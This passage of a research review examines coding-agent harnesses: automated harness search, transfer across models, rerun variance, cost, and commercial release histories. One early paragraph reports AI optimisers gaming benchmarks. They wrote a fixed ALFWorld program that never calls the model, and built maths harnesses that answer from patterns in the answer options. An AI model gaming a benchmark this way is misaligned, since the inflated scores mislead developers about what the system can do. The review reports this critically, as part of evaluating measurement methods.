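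VeRO directly compares simple and refined starting points. On the question-answering benchmark GAIA, a minimal agent gained up to 11.5 points, while one with more tools and detailed instructions gained up to 6.9. The pattern was the same on two other benchmarks that the optimiser had not worked on.

Testing on unseen tasks doesn't catch harnesses that exploit a flaw present throughout the benchmark. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the optimisers in *AGL-SKILL* raised the score from 58% to nearly 100%, mostly by writing a fixed program that plays the game without calling the model. On a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, most runs produced harnesses that answered some questions using only patterns in the answer options. These harnesses also pass a test on unseen tasks because the same patterns occur there, but their scores don't measure how well the fixed model can work.

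The other three benchmarks are more informative. The spreadsheet-editing score rose from 28% to 69%, partly because most of the new harnesses retried after a failed execution. Scores on the two question-answering benchmarks rose by 22 and 6 points. The improved agents cost more to run on all three.

### Do discovered harnesses help other models?

If a harness found with one model also helps other models, the search has probably found something generally useful. Otherwise, developers have to run a new search for each model.

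The largest gain from moving a harness to a different model comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the harness found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its score on 200 SWE-bench tasks rose from 19.0% with the starting harness to 59.5%. The same change raised o3-mini's score from 23% to 33%. But Anthropic had reported 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its custom harness. Although the 59.5% and 62.3% scores come from different sets of tasks, they suggest that the starting harness suited the newer model badly. Most of the 40-point gain restored what the model could already do in an ordinary harness.

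Meta-Harness used an automated search to find a way of retrieving solved mathematics problems as examples, and chose the best method using GPT-OSS-20B. It then tested that method on 200 new problems with GPT-OSS-20B and four other models. All five models scored higher than they did without examples, by 4.7 points on average. Retrieving examples by standard keyword search achieved 3.4 of those points, so the method found automatically added 1.3.

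VeRO tested most broadly whether harnesses transfer between models, and it found the weakest transfer. Ursekar and colleagues took harnesses found with GPT-4.1 mini and ran them with other models in 22 combinations of harness, model and task. Scores rose in 12, fell in 9 and stayed the same in 1. The only changes larger than 8 points were on customer-service tasks, where one harness added 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24 for GPT-4.1. Some of the other harnesses had not helped GPT-4.1 mini either, so there was no gain to transfer. But the gain on factual questions, which had been as high as 11 points with GPT-4.1 mini, shrank to 2 points with GPT-4.1 and disappeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

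A harness can also fail to transfer to new kinds of tasks. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) reran Meta-Harness on three text-classification datasets, one of which asks for the criminal charges in a legal case. The search produced a rule that selects instructions based on the number and length of the possible labels. For one combination, the instructions allow several labels, which suits a case with several charges. The rule also selected those instructions for a dataset of bank customers' questions, where only one label is correct. The model gave two labels for one question and got it wrong.

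That harness was slightly better than the original on two of three new datasets, with one attempt at each item. Lee's team had found a better result. Its harness averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-made alternative. Both teams' rules are readable code, so a developer can at least look for assumptions that won't hold elsewhere.

### Why it matters which model does the optimising

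When a newer model designs a harness for an older one, any gain partly reflects the newer model's ability. If Claude Opus 5 rewrites the harness of GPT-5.4-mini, the weights of GPT-5.4-mini stay fixed, but the gain may not have been possible when that model came out. Lee and colleagues believe their method became practical only after coding agents improved around early 2026.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), by several of VeRO's creators, gives the best evidence on the size of this effect. For each task, five optimisers started from the same harness, with the same target model and limit on evaluations, and a hidden test set. The table shows how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score each optimiser closed while working in OpenCode. The tasks are searching a set of documents (OfficeQA), research in a fixed collection of web pages (BrowseComp-Plus)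 and terminal work.

| Optimiser | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 48% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14% | 2% | 4% |

If an agent started at 40%, closing 63% of the gap would bring it to about 78%, while closing 14% would bring it to about 48%. The optimiser's own harness made less difference on average, though GPT-5.6 Sol closed 49% of the gap on OfficeQA in Codex. The experiment didn't limit how much reasoning the optimisers could do, so some of the differences may come from extra computation.

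HarnessOpt-Bench also gives some reason to doubt Meta-Harness's finding that access to full run records helps. Its optimisers rarely inspected failures in detail, and those that did so more often didn't gain more. That is only a correlation, and optimisers may read more when they are stuck. Meta-Harness's experiment is better evidence, but it covered only text classification.

Turbo Harness also shows that the gain depends on which model edits the harness. Without extra training, Qwen3.5-9B did not improve Haiku 4.5's pass rate when it patched the harness. Sonnet 4.5 raised the rate from 50.7% to 55.3%, and Opus 4.6 raised it to 61.3%. All three models worked from the same summary of earlier edits.

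This affects what would happen if companies stopped training stronger models. The strongest existing models could still redesign the harnesses of weaker and cheaper ones, and the results above suggest large gains where those harnesses are simple. But no stronger model could redesign the harnesses of the strongest ones. In the closest existing cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 30 points starting from a harness with two tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.7 points starting from a refined harness. Both scores come from tasks used in the search. The best models already run in refined harnesses, so the Opus 4.6 result is probably the better guide to what they could gain by this method.

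## Do the gains survive controlled comparison?

A coding agent's score varies between identical runs because the agent doesn't pass the same tasks each time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a study in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agents on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each setting. Scores from identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent.

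Few reports of harness gains include a rerun, so when two harnesses score only a few points apart, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the harness and how much from chance.

### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. As a baseline, they reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed. These harnesses are a good test of what engineering adds because mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell, while the other two are full products.

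The tasks are two separate sets from SWE-bench Verified. One contains the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, where Liu and Han thought the harness would matter most. The other contains 447 easier tasks, enough to detect smaller differences. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four of them also attempted the larger set.

The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks passed in each run. Two runs have a smaller total because infrastructure faults spoiled one or two attempts.

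| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

No harness leads consistently. Each of the three comes first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all the models, Claude Code leads mini-SWE-agent by 0.4 points and OpenCode by 1.5 points, but both leads could easily be due to chance.

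The next table gives pass rates on the larger set. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 cover the 391 tasks it completed in all three harnesses.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

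Across these four models, Claude Code leads mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On bug fixes like these, a full commercial harness has almost no average advantage over a plain shell. The evidence about single models is weaker, because the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points in only eight of the table's 12 comparisons of two harnesses on the same model.

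Claude Opus 5.5 is the only frontier model that ran in all three harnesses, and Claude Code is its native harness. Claude Code has no lead on the hard tasks and leads by about 2 points on the larger set, which could be chance. A real 2-point gain would still matter, because the model fails only about 7% of the larger set in mini-SWE-agent, and the gain would remove more than a quarter of those failures.

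### What a rerun changes

Liu and Han also counted flips, the tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. On the hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for both reruns and harness swaps. It was 26% when they kept the harness and changed the model. Most flips cancel out, so pass rates change less than individual outcomes do.

If each harness were good at particular tasks, a harness that alone passed a task in the first run should usually do so again in the second. Liu and Han checked this with the two Qwen models. On 12 tasks, exactly one of the two harnesses being compared passed in each run. The same harness passed both times on 5 of these tasks, and a different one passed each time on the other 7. When they compared the two models this way, the same model passed both times on 10 of 15 such tasks. The numbers are small, but the agents' edits fit the same pattern. A model edited nearly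 the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun, while a different model more often edited different files.

An equal flip rate makes single runs hard to trust. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed five more hard tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but in the second all three harnesses passed 24. The harness could still have an effect, since the flips from a harness swap could mostly favor one harness.

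A larger set of tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which would be statistically significant if that were the only run. Over both runs, the difference is 1.8 points and not significant.

### Two exceptions in opposite directions

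With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. Part of the cause was a limit of about 32,000 tokens per reply. When long reasoning hit that limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. OpenCode failed 33 tasks after a reply was cut off, usually before the model had edited anything. When Liu and Han excluded every task on which either agent had hit a limit or had an infrastructure fault, the gaps shrank to 3.4 and 4.6 points. The reply limit therefore seems to explain about half of the gap.

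Attempts to fix this fault had unclear results, though it should be easy to fix. Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on 73 affected tasks, and passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which could be chance. They also added Claude Code's request to continue and tested it on 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed either after a cut or without editing anything. The pass rate was 63% with the request and 59% without it, so most new attempts passed even when the harness was unchanged.

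OpenCode had the opposite result with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It passed 27 of the hard tasks in both runs, 14 percentage points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, which passed 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. Liu and Han don't identify a cause. The 14-point lead is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, so chance has probably exaggerated it. Still, OpenCode's position relative to the other harnesses varied between models more than chance would usually produce, so at least some of these differences are likely to be real. A team can't assume that the best harness for one model will be the best for another.

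### The difference in cost

The harness mattered more for cost, but only with some models. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as OpenCode in one run and 4.0 times as much in the other. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, so the higher cost brought no clear improvement.

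Liu and Han trace these differences to the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every call, the amount of history the harness keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. The instructions and tool descriptions total about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with Claude Code's 104, and used the most tokens of the three.

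### Other tests of competent harnesses

Liu and Han relied on public tasks that the models may have memorised. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 tasks that the models are unlikely to have seen. Of these, 61 come from a company's private code and 19 are programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. The study compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses with deepagents, an open-source harness that works with models from many developers. Each agent attempted each task twice.

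| Model | Native harness | deepagents | Native harness's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither harness clearly leads in Arjmandi's results, but the intervals are wide. They include the leads of 4 to 5 points that the Terminal-Bench team measured for native harnesses over Terminus 2 with the same two models. Arjmandi's results are therefore compatible with a modest native advantage or none.

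The result for Opus 4.8 also depends on how unfinished runs are graded. Each run had a 20-minute limit, which deepagents reached in 32 of its 160 runs and the native harness reached once. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of deepagents' 32 unfinished runs passed. An early plan would have counted all unfinished runs as failures, which would have given the native harness a lead of nearly 6 points. Both rules are reasonable, and the plan's rule suits a developer who wants the agent to finish on its own within 20 minutes.

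Harnesses can also differ on particular kinds of work when the average difference is near zero. With Opus 4.8, the native harness trailed by 9 points on the company's code and led by 24 on the contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and had only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

In a larger comparison, Dan and colleagues tested three open-weight models on all 642 SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks, using mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another open-source harness.

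| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The harness made little difference for the two stronger models, which already solved nearly every task, but Inkling scored 6 to 8 points lower in Pi than in the other two harnesses. Across all attempts, the task explains 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model and harness figures would probably be higher with a wider range of models and harnesses.

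The cost results resemble Liu and Han's. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness. HarnessTax, a study by Pan and colleagues, tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi on samples of 30 tasks from two benchmarks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that it too found that the harness affects cost far more than success.

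### How reliable is the 40-fold token gap?

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, with one run each on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap, of four tasks, approached statistical significance. But OpenCode appeared to use about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, the largest difference in token use in these comparisons.

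That ratio is probably much too high. Goose's reported total is about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus and fewer with MiniMax M2.5. This is less than the fixed text in mini-SWE-agent, one of the lightest harnesses in use, and an agent normally has to resend its instructions and history on every turn. Goose reports its total differently from the other two harnesses, and the figure may leave out most of what it sent. OpenCode and OpenHands count the same kinds of tokens, and their totals differ by only 1.4-fold with one model and 1.8-fold with the other.

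Token counts are easy to get wrong. The first version of Arjmandi's study counted cached text twice for deepagents, and Arjmandi later withdrew the cost ratios based on that count. In the corrected figures, deepagents costs about 1.2 times as much per solved task as the native harness with GPT-5.5, and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus 4.8. However, it is still uncertain which harness costs more with Opus, because 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage records.

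### What can inflate a gap

Other studies report much larger effects on pass rates. A blog post, *When the Harness Outweighs the Model* (2026), cites three papers as evidence that the harness matters at least as much as the model. In one of them, Claw-SWE-bench, pass rates spanned 27.4 points across five harnesses running the same model.

But Liu and Han point out that one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. An adapter is the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, for instance by passing on the task and collecting the finished edit. If the adapter looked for the edit in the wrong folder, a correct fix to the online shop's discount function would count as a failure. Since an adapter can change a score by 54 points, a 27-point gap between harnesses may largely reflect how well each one was connected to the benchmark.

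Milder versions of this problem affect careful studies too. OpenCode downloads its search program when it first needs it. Liu and Han's setup was offline, so the download failed and they had to install the program in advance. Dan and colleagues had to repair some of the test environments before Pi and OpenCode would install. Even then, 13 attempts failed because these harnesses and the grader used different versions of a standard program.

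Scores also depend on the machine used for the test. In a test by Anthropic, changing the computing resources alone changed the score by 6 points. Arjmandi had to give deepagents more memory after some of its runs crashed. A harness that runs several programs at once could score lower than a simpler one on a small machine but higher on a larger one.

Tuning on the test tasks can also widen a gap, as it may have done for LangChain and Meta-Harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

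Web access can produce an even larger false gain. In Liu and Han's discarded early runs, 96% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the real fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

### When large gains are real

Some large gaps come from controlled comparisons. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested six harnesses with three lightweight open-weight models. All 18 combinations attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the same model server and grading. The table shows how many tasks each combination solved.

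| Harness | Devstral-Small | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 44 | 51 | 61 |
| OpenHands | 54 | 42 | 63 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 49 | 57 |
| SWE-agent | 31 | 51 | 22 |
| AutoCodeRover | 27 | 28 | 19 |
| Agentless | 17 | 23 | 39 |

With the same model, the best and worst harnesses score 28 to 44 points apart. Much of this gap comes from the bottom two rows, AutoCodeRover and Agentless. Both lead the model through set stages, and Zhao's team ran them without the stage that tests the finished fix. Among OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, the gap is only 6 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 9 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and much of that could be due to chance.

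Devstral-Small's scores with OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent still differ by 32 points. Its developers built it together with the makers of OpenHands, so it may rely on behaviors that only OpenHands supports. This gap, like the losses of up to 29 points in models moved from the harness they were trained on, shows that a model can perform far below its ability in a harness that doesn't suit it.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the six harnesses together solved 79 tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next, while the best single harness solved 63. Six runs of one harness would also solve more tasks between them than a single run does, and the study did not rerun any harness to measure how many more, so the difference may not mean that each harness is good at different tasks.

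A harness may matter most when it stops the model from finishing, which would explain why some tests found large gaps and others small ones. Lewis and Fan's team found large gains from context management in small context windows and little or none in large ones. The tests with small gaps removed most such obstacles. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps per task, and Dan's team provided 50 minutes and a context window of a million tokens. The harnesses in these tests could all run code, edit files and recover from ordinary mistakes.

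Even when an obstacle remained, it sometimes lowered the score only slightly. In one of Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. The other two harnesses shorten their history and had room to continue, yet between them they passed only 3 of those 11 tasks. The rest were mostly too hard for the model, so better context management could have added at most about 7 points.

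The likely gain for a fixed model therefore depends on the starting point. A team could gain tens of points if its harness cuts the model off, confuses it with unfamiliar tools or prevents it from running tests. For a capable model that already has a competent harness and enough time and space, current evidence suggests a gain of a few points at most on short coding tasks, though the best models have few failures left to fix on these benchmarks.

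### Large gaps that remain unexplained

Several gaps don't fit this account. Nobody has explained OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Inkling's trouble with Pi. In Zhao and colleagues' test, SWE-agent solved 22 tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next, compared with 57 for mini-SWE-agent, but with GLM-4.7-Flash it tied for first place. If SWE-agent were simply a bad harness, it should have done badly with both models.

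*Harness-Bench* (2026) reports even larger reversals on 26 tasks that involve images or other media as well as text. Kimi K3 scored 60.9 in Claude Code and 28.1 in Codex, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 52.9 in Claude Code and 71.2 in Codex. The tasks aren't a standard coding test, and there are only 26 of them, but gaps this large are hard to dismiss as chance. A faulty connection between Codex and Kimi K3 could explain that model's low score there, although the scores alone don't show a fault.

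Switching harnesses can therefore sometimes help a fixed model a great deal, even when both harnesses are well made, but nobody can yet predict which pairings of model and harness will do well. When a team tries many harnesses, the top score is partly luck, so the team should test the winner again before counting the gain.

### How small a difference can a test detect?

When two harnesses both pass a task or both fail it, the result doesn't help to rank them. Only the disagreements do. If one harness alone passes b of n tasks and the other alone passes c, then:

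difference in pass rate = (b − c) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

With 45 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, the two harnesses get different results on about six tasks. If one harness wins all six, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, just below the usual 5% threshold. If one wins five and the other wins one, the probability rises to 22%. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

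Their larger set can detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. At a similar flip rate, a single run of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench could detect a gap of roughly 12 points equally reliably, and detecting a 2-point gap would take nearly 3,000 tasks. Repeated runs also provide more data, and Bjarnason's team estimated that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Most small improvements in published harness work are therefore below what the usual test can detect, though some may still be real.

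Comparing two harnesses on a single project is even harder. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave agents one task, to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of harness and model 52 times. They scored each finished program by how often it ranked a late flight above an on-time one. Scores for repeated runs of the same pairing typically varied by more than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.

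With three runs on each side, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the harnesses reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. These figures come from only one task, and a harness that regularly fails would be much easier to spot. But a few trials aren't enough to rank two good harnesses, so a developer might do better to choose by cost or convenience.

### What a comparison should disclose

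Zhang and colleagues recommend naming the harness with every published agent score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* goes further and recommends ranking harness-model pairs and listing token use and waiting time beside the pass rate. Liu and Han recommend reporting a rerun with every claimed difference, which is probably the most useful addition because it shows whether the gap is larger than chance variation.

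Readers need more than a harness's name to interpret its score. Claw-SWE-bench reports both 19.1% and 73.4% for a harness with the same name, and deepagents' standing with Opus 4.8 depends on how the grader treats unfinished work. Readers also need to know the harness version, the adapter, the time and memory limits, whether the agent could reach the internet, and whether anyone tuned the harness on the test tasks.

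## Did commercial coding products improve between model releases?

Companies that sell coding agents update them frequently, and most updates change the harness. If these updates made the agents better at fixing bugs, a new release should fix more bugs than an old one running the same model. Three research teams have published results that allow this comparison, and none of the results shows a clear gain.

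### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness for its Qwen models. They hosted the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct on their own server, so nobody could replace the model during the study. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 10 minutes per task. The 20 easy, 25 medium and 5 hard tasks roughly matched the benchmark's mix of difficulty.

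The pass rate averaged 30.5% and had no significant upward trend. The best release, at 39%, was one of the earliest, and the worst scored 23%. Token use rose 71%, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

Ben Sghaier's team link this increase to the model taking 18% more turns and to growth of about 8% in the text that opens each run, which includes the instructions and tool descriptions. Together, these changes would probably raise token use by only 30% to 40%, even counting the history that every call resends. Longer tool output or a few very long runs may explain the rest of the increase.

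About 12% of tasks passed in one of a release's two runs and failed in the other, close to the 13% that Liu and Han found on harder tasks. At that rate, chance alone would rarely produce a 16-point gap between the best and worst of 35 releases, so some updates probably changed the pass rate. Identifying them is much harder. The pass rate rose from 27% to 34% in a release that corrected five lines of default sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. The correction may have helped, but chance would produce a 7-point change once or twice in 34 updates.

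The increases in token use are easier to trace. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and used 52% more tokens per task, while the pass rate stayed at 26%. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Both changes passed the project's automated tests, which check that the code works but not how many tokens the agent uses. The paper's figures for individual releases are not fully consistent (it gives version 0.5.0 both 450,000 and 561,000 tokens per task), so the overall trend is more reliable than the change from one release to the next.

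Releases with a larger share of new-feature code tended to have higher pass rates and use more tokens. But the number of bug reports correlated even more strongly with the pass rate, and bug reports are very unlikely to make an agent better, so these correlations are poor evidence of what caused the changes.

The study covers one harness with one model, and it leaves out the first eight releases because they could not connect to a local model. Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, so even its early releases had a working agent loop. The 10-minute limit may also have hurt the scores of later releases, which take more turns. Still, a steady gain of more than about 6 points on these tasks would probably have been visible across 35 releases.

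### A year-old Claude Code

Liu and Han tested a longer gap. They ran Claude Opus 5 on their 45 hard tasks in Claude Code 1.0.100, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2025, and in a release one year newer. The old release passed 34 tasks, and the new one passed 36, 35 and 35 in three runs. With so few tasks, a gain of several points is still possible, but a very large one is unlikely.

The old release cost $0.73 per task, while the new one cost between $1.51 and $1.83, mainly because its default setting, unlike the old one's, has the model reason at length before it answers. As a result, the model wrote about four times as much text.

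This comparison may understate what the updates did for older models. Opus 5 is much stronger than the models Anthropic had when it built the old release, and it seems to complete short bug fixes with almost any workable set of tools. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from the new release, the model passed 36 and 37 tasks in two runs. When they removed the shell instead, it passed 34.

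In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) compared two releases that were much closer together, using more tasks. They ran a fine-tuned Qwen model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code 2.0.76 and 2.1.73. The pass rate rose from 52.8% to 54.6%, or from 55.8% to 57.2% when the model first wrote a plan. Either rise could be due to chance. The newer release may still be slightly better, because they had trained the model on sessions from the older release, which if anything favored the older one.

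### What vendors report about their own updates

Vendors rarely publish the effect of a product change with the model held fixed. In one of the better examples, an experiment by Cursor, semantic search raised the share of code that users kept by only 0.3%. Liu and Han report that Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, advertises that its ZCode harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same GLM model. That figure compares two companies' harnesses, so it doesn't show that ZCode has improved. The difference is also small enough that chance could explain it.

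The most detailed account of a coding product changing while its models stayed fixed describes a decline. In April 2026, after six weeks of user complaints, Anthropic explained that three changes to Claude Code had lowered its quality. The model weights did not change during that period, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

| Change to Claude Code | Dates in 2026 | Purpose | Result |
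|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated the deletion at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Less delay when a user returned to a session | The agent seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| New instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter replies | Coding quality fell |

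The cut in reasoning effort mostly reduced computation. The other two changes were ordinary harness changes, and they show how easily a small edit can do harm. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that the instruction to write less caused a 3% drop in an evaluation. The deletion bug was a fault in context management. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the harness should have cleared old reasoning only once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that changes to context management were also among the changes most often associated with lower quality in Qwen Code.

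Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks at medium effort, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. When users complained, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Evaluations that can miss a decline users notice can also miss an improvement, so Qwen Code's flat pass rate doesn't prove that its users gained nothing from six months of updates.

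Repairs of this kind can also look like progress. Someone who tested Claude Code in early April and again in late April might have measured a real gain with the same model, but much of that gain would only have been a return to February's quality.

Users of Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI have posted similar complaints about updates, and Ben Sghaier's team collected some of them. The complaints include no controlled measurements, so they are much weaker evidence than Anthropic's own account.

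### A product written entirely by Codex

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, makes the most ambitious claim for work on the software around a model. In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started building an internal product from an empty repository, with a rule that people would write none of the code. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. The number of engineers directing the work grew from three to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

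Progress was slow at first, "not because Codex was incapable, but because the environment was underspecified". When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked what tool or information it lacked and had Codex build it. The main additions were:

- A way to start a separate copy of the product for each change, so that Codex could operate it in a browser and read its logs.
- A short AGENTS.md file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. It replaced one long instruction file, which had crowded out the task and quickly gone out of date.
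- Automated rules that reject code with the wrong structure, and whose error messages tell the agent how to fix it.
- Agents that review most of the changes, and background tasks that clean up poor code. The engineers had previously spent every Friday on this cleaning.

The claim is plausible, because a model can't check a web page it can't open, and the largest gains in controlled experiments also came from removing such obstacles. But Lopopolo reports no comparison that separates the effect of the environment from that of the model. He names GPT-5 as the model used to set up the repository but doesn't say which models the team used afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex during those months, and a team inside the company probably switched to them.

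Better models, a better environment and more practice could all have sped up the work. Running the original GPT-5 in the finished environment would help separate these causes by showing whether it could now do tasks it had failed in the first weeks.

Most of this work also went into one repository, not into Codex as other customers receive it. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment. The case is therefore better evidence of what a skilled customer can add to a coding agent than of how much the product improved.

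### Why product histories rarely isolate the harness

A vendor can replace a model without the customer doing anything. When DeepSeek retired DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it sent requests made under the old API name to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode passed 19 of the 45 hard tasks with the old model and 27 with the new one. A developer using OpenCode through that name could have seen this improvement without changing any settings, and might well have credited the latest OpenCode update.

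Users also make the opposite mistake. Most coding agents update themselves or press users to update, but users tend to blame the model when quality falls. The title of Ben Sghaier and colleagues' paper refers to this mistake.

A product can also use more than one model at a time. Claude Code, for example, can hand searches to a smaller model. Thangarajah and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B in Claude Code and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a plan for each task. The pass rate rose from 42.8% to 57.8%, although the model that edited the code stayed the same. A vendor could advertise that 15-point gain as a better harness, even though it depended on a second, much stronger model.

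Release notes would be better evidence if they stated the model and the harness version, as *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends for leaderboard entries. They would also need to include a test of the new model with the old harness, because without it readers can't tell how much the new model and the new harness each contributed.

### Training a model for its native harness

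Even that test is hard to interpret when a company trains its model for its own harness. An OpenAI engineer confirmed that the company does this with its Codex models, in a post that Willison (2026) discusses. Thangarajah and colleagues measured how much the effect of such training can depend on the harness. They tested open-weight models that other teams had fine-tuned on coding sessions recorded in OpenHands, and the original versions of those models. The table shows their pass rates on SWE-bench Verified.

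| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned by Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned by SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

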